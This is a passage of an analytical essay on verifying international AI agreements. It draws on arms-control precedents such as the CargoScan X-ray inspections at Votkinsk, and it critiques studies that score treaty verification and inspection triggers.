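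Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from factory to data centre, because only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. This would require much less access to models than monitoring chips already in use. But they consider only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

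Verifying that chips are switched off exposes fewer secrets than any other check, because idle chips aren't processing anything. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a verified shutdown as the fallback when other methods leave doubt. But a shutdown also gives up the benefits of the data centre, and governments would accept that only if they were badly frightened.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The X-ray device that American inspectors used at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty is a precedent for a sensor that reveals only what inspectors need to check. According to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website, Soviet negotiators themselves proposed letting the Americans weigh, measure and scan railcars large enough to hold a missile banned by the treaty. The scan would show the length and diameter of the missile in its canister.

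Even this simple measurement took time to arrange. The treaty took effect in 1988, but the two governments did not settle the rules for the equipment until December 1989. In March 1990 a dispute over the X-ray system, called CargoScan, drew in Secretary of State James Baker. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the complaint was thought to be the highest-level yet under the treaty, and that officials feared critics would use it to oppose the next arms agreements. The two sides then changed how the machine worked without reducing what the treaty allowed it to measure, and it was running by the end of March.

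A power meter is probably the nearest equivalent in a data centre to a machine that measures missiles, because it measures one physical quantity and reveals nothing about the model. But a missile's dimensions could identify its type, whereas 50 megawatts of computing could be legal or illegal depending on the calculation. To check the calculation, a device would have to handle the secret material itself, and the host would have to believe that it reported only whether the calculation was legal. The superpowers needed nearly two years to agree on a machine for measuring missiles. AI verification would need far more complicated devices, and they would have to be in place before the technology changed again.

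### What the Uppsala studies add

Two projects from the April 2026 research event at Uppsala use the Alva Myrdal Centre's database to draw lessons for AI. In one, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements, using weights they chose themselves, and found a gap of about 14 points between high-risk and low-risk weapons. From this they conclude that AI regulation could reasonably become stricter as models become more capable. For frontier AI they expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events, because deep access to models and training data would be harder to introduce and justify.

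The scores for dangerous weapons are modest. Miars and colleagues say the Open Skies Treaty's score of 36.47 is above the average for high-risk agreements. The average for low-risk agreements is below 22.5.

Their advice for AI also fits poorly with their findings on arms. They consider depth of access and the rules that trigger inspections the most important parts of a verification system, yet they expect AI agreements to lack most of that access. If a data centre's owner only has to file reports, it can leave out the training run that matters.

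The sample of 31 scores is too small to measure the 14-point gap precisely. The eight scores quoted in the article have a standard deviation of about 19 points. If all 31 were spread as widely and divided almost evenly between high and low risk, the 95 per cent interval for the gap would run from about 0 to 28 points. The eight are mostly the highest and lowest scores, so the true spread is probably smaller and the interval narrower, but still wide.

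The choice of weights adds to the uncertainty. Suppose one treaty scores 90 for its number of inspection mechanisms and 40 for access, while another scores 50 and 75. With equal weights, which Miars and colleagues use for these two variables, the first treaty scores higher overall, by 65 to 62.5. If access counts 1.5 times as much, the second scores higher, by 65 to 60. Their online tool makes this problem visible but can't show which weights are right. To determine that, a researcher would need to know how often each treaty's inspectors caught real violations, and undetected violations rarely leave a record.

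The second project is about what triggers an inspection or consultation. In *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, Schwab compares nuclear agreements with those on chemical and biological weapons to see whether the nuclear ones have a distinct design that could transfer to AI. She includes only agreements from 1963 onwards that have at least two parties and that the United States, Russia or China signed.

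These rules suit a study of the great powers but leave very few chemical and biological agreements to compare, so one unusual treaty could change the result. The sample also excludes talks that failed, perhaps because the parties could not agree on a trigger. Schwab describes AI development as centred on states, although private companies build most frontier systems.

In nuclear agreements, a date or another government's suspicion often triggers an inspection. An AI agreement could instead base the timing of checks on a quantity that developers already record. Baker and colleagues, for example, suggest testing models each time their training compute or performance on standard tests rises by a set amount. Developers would have to report those figures honestly, and checking their reports would again require access to the data centre.
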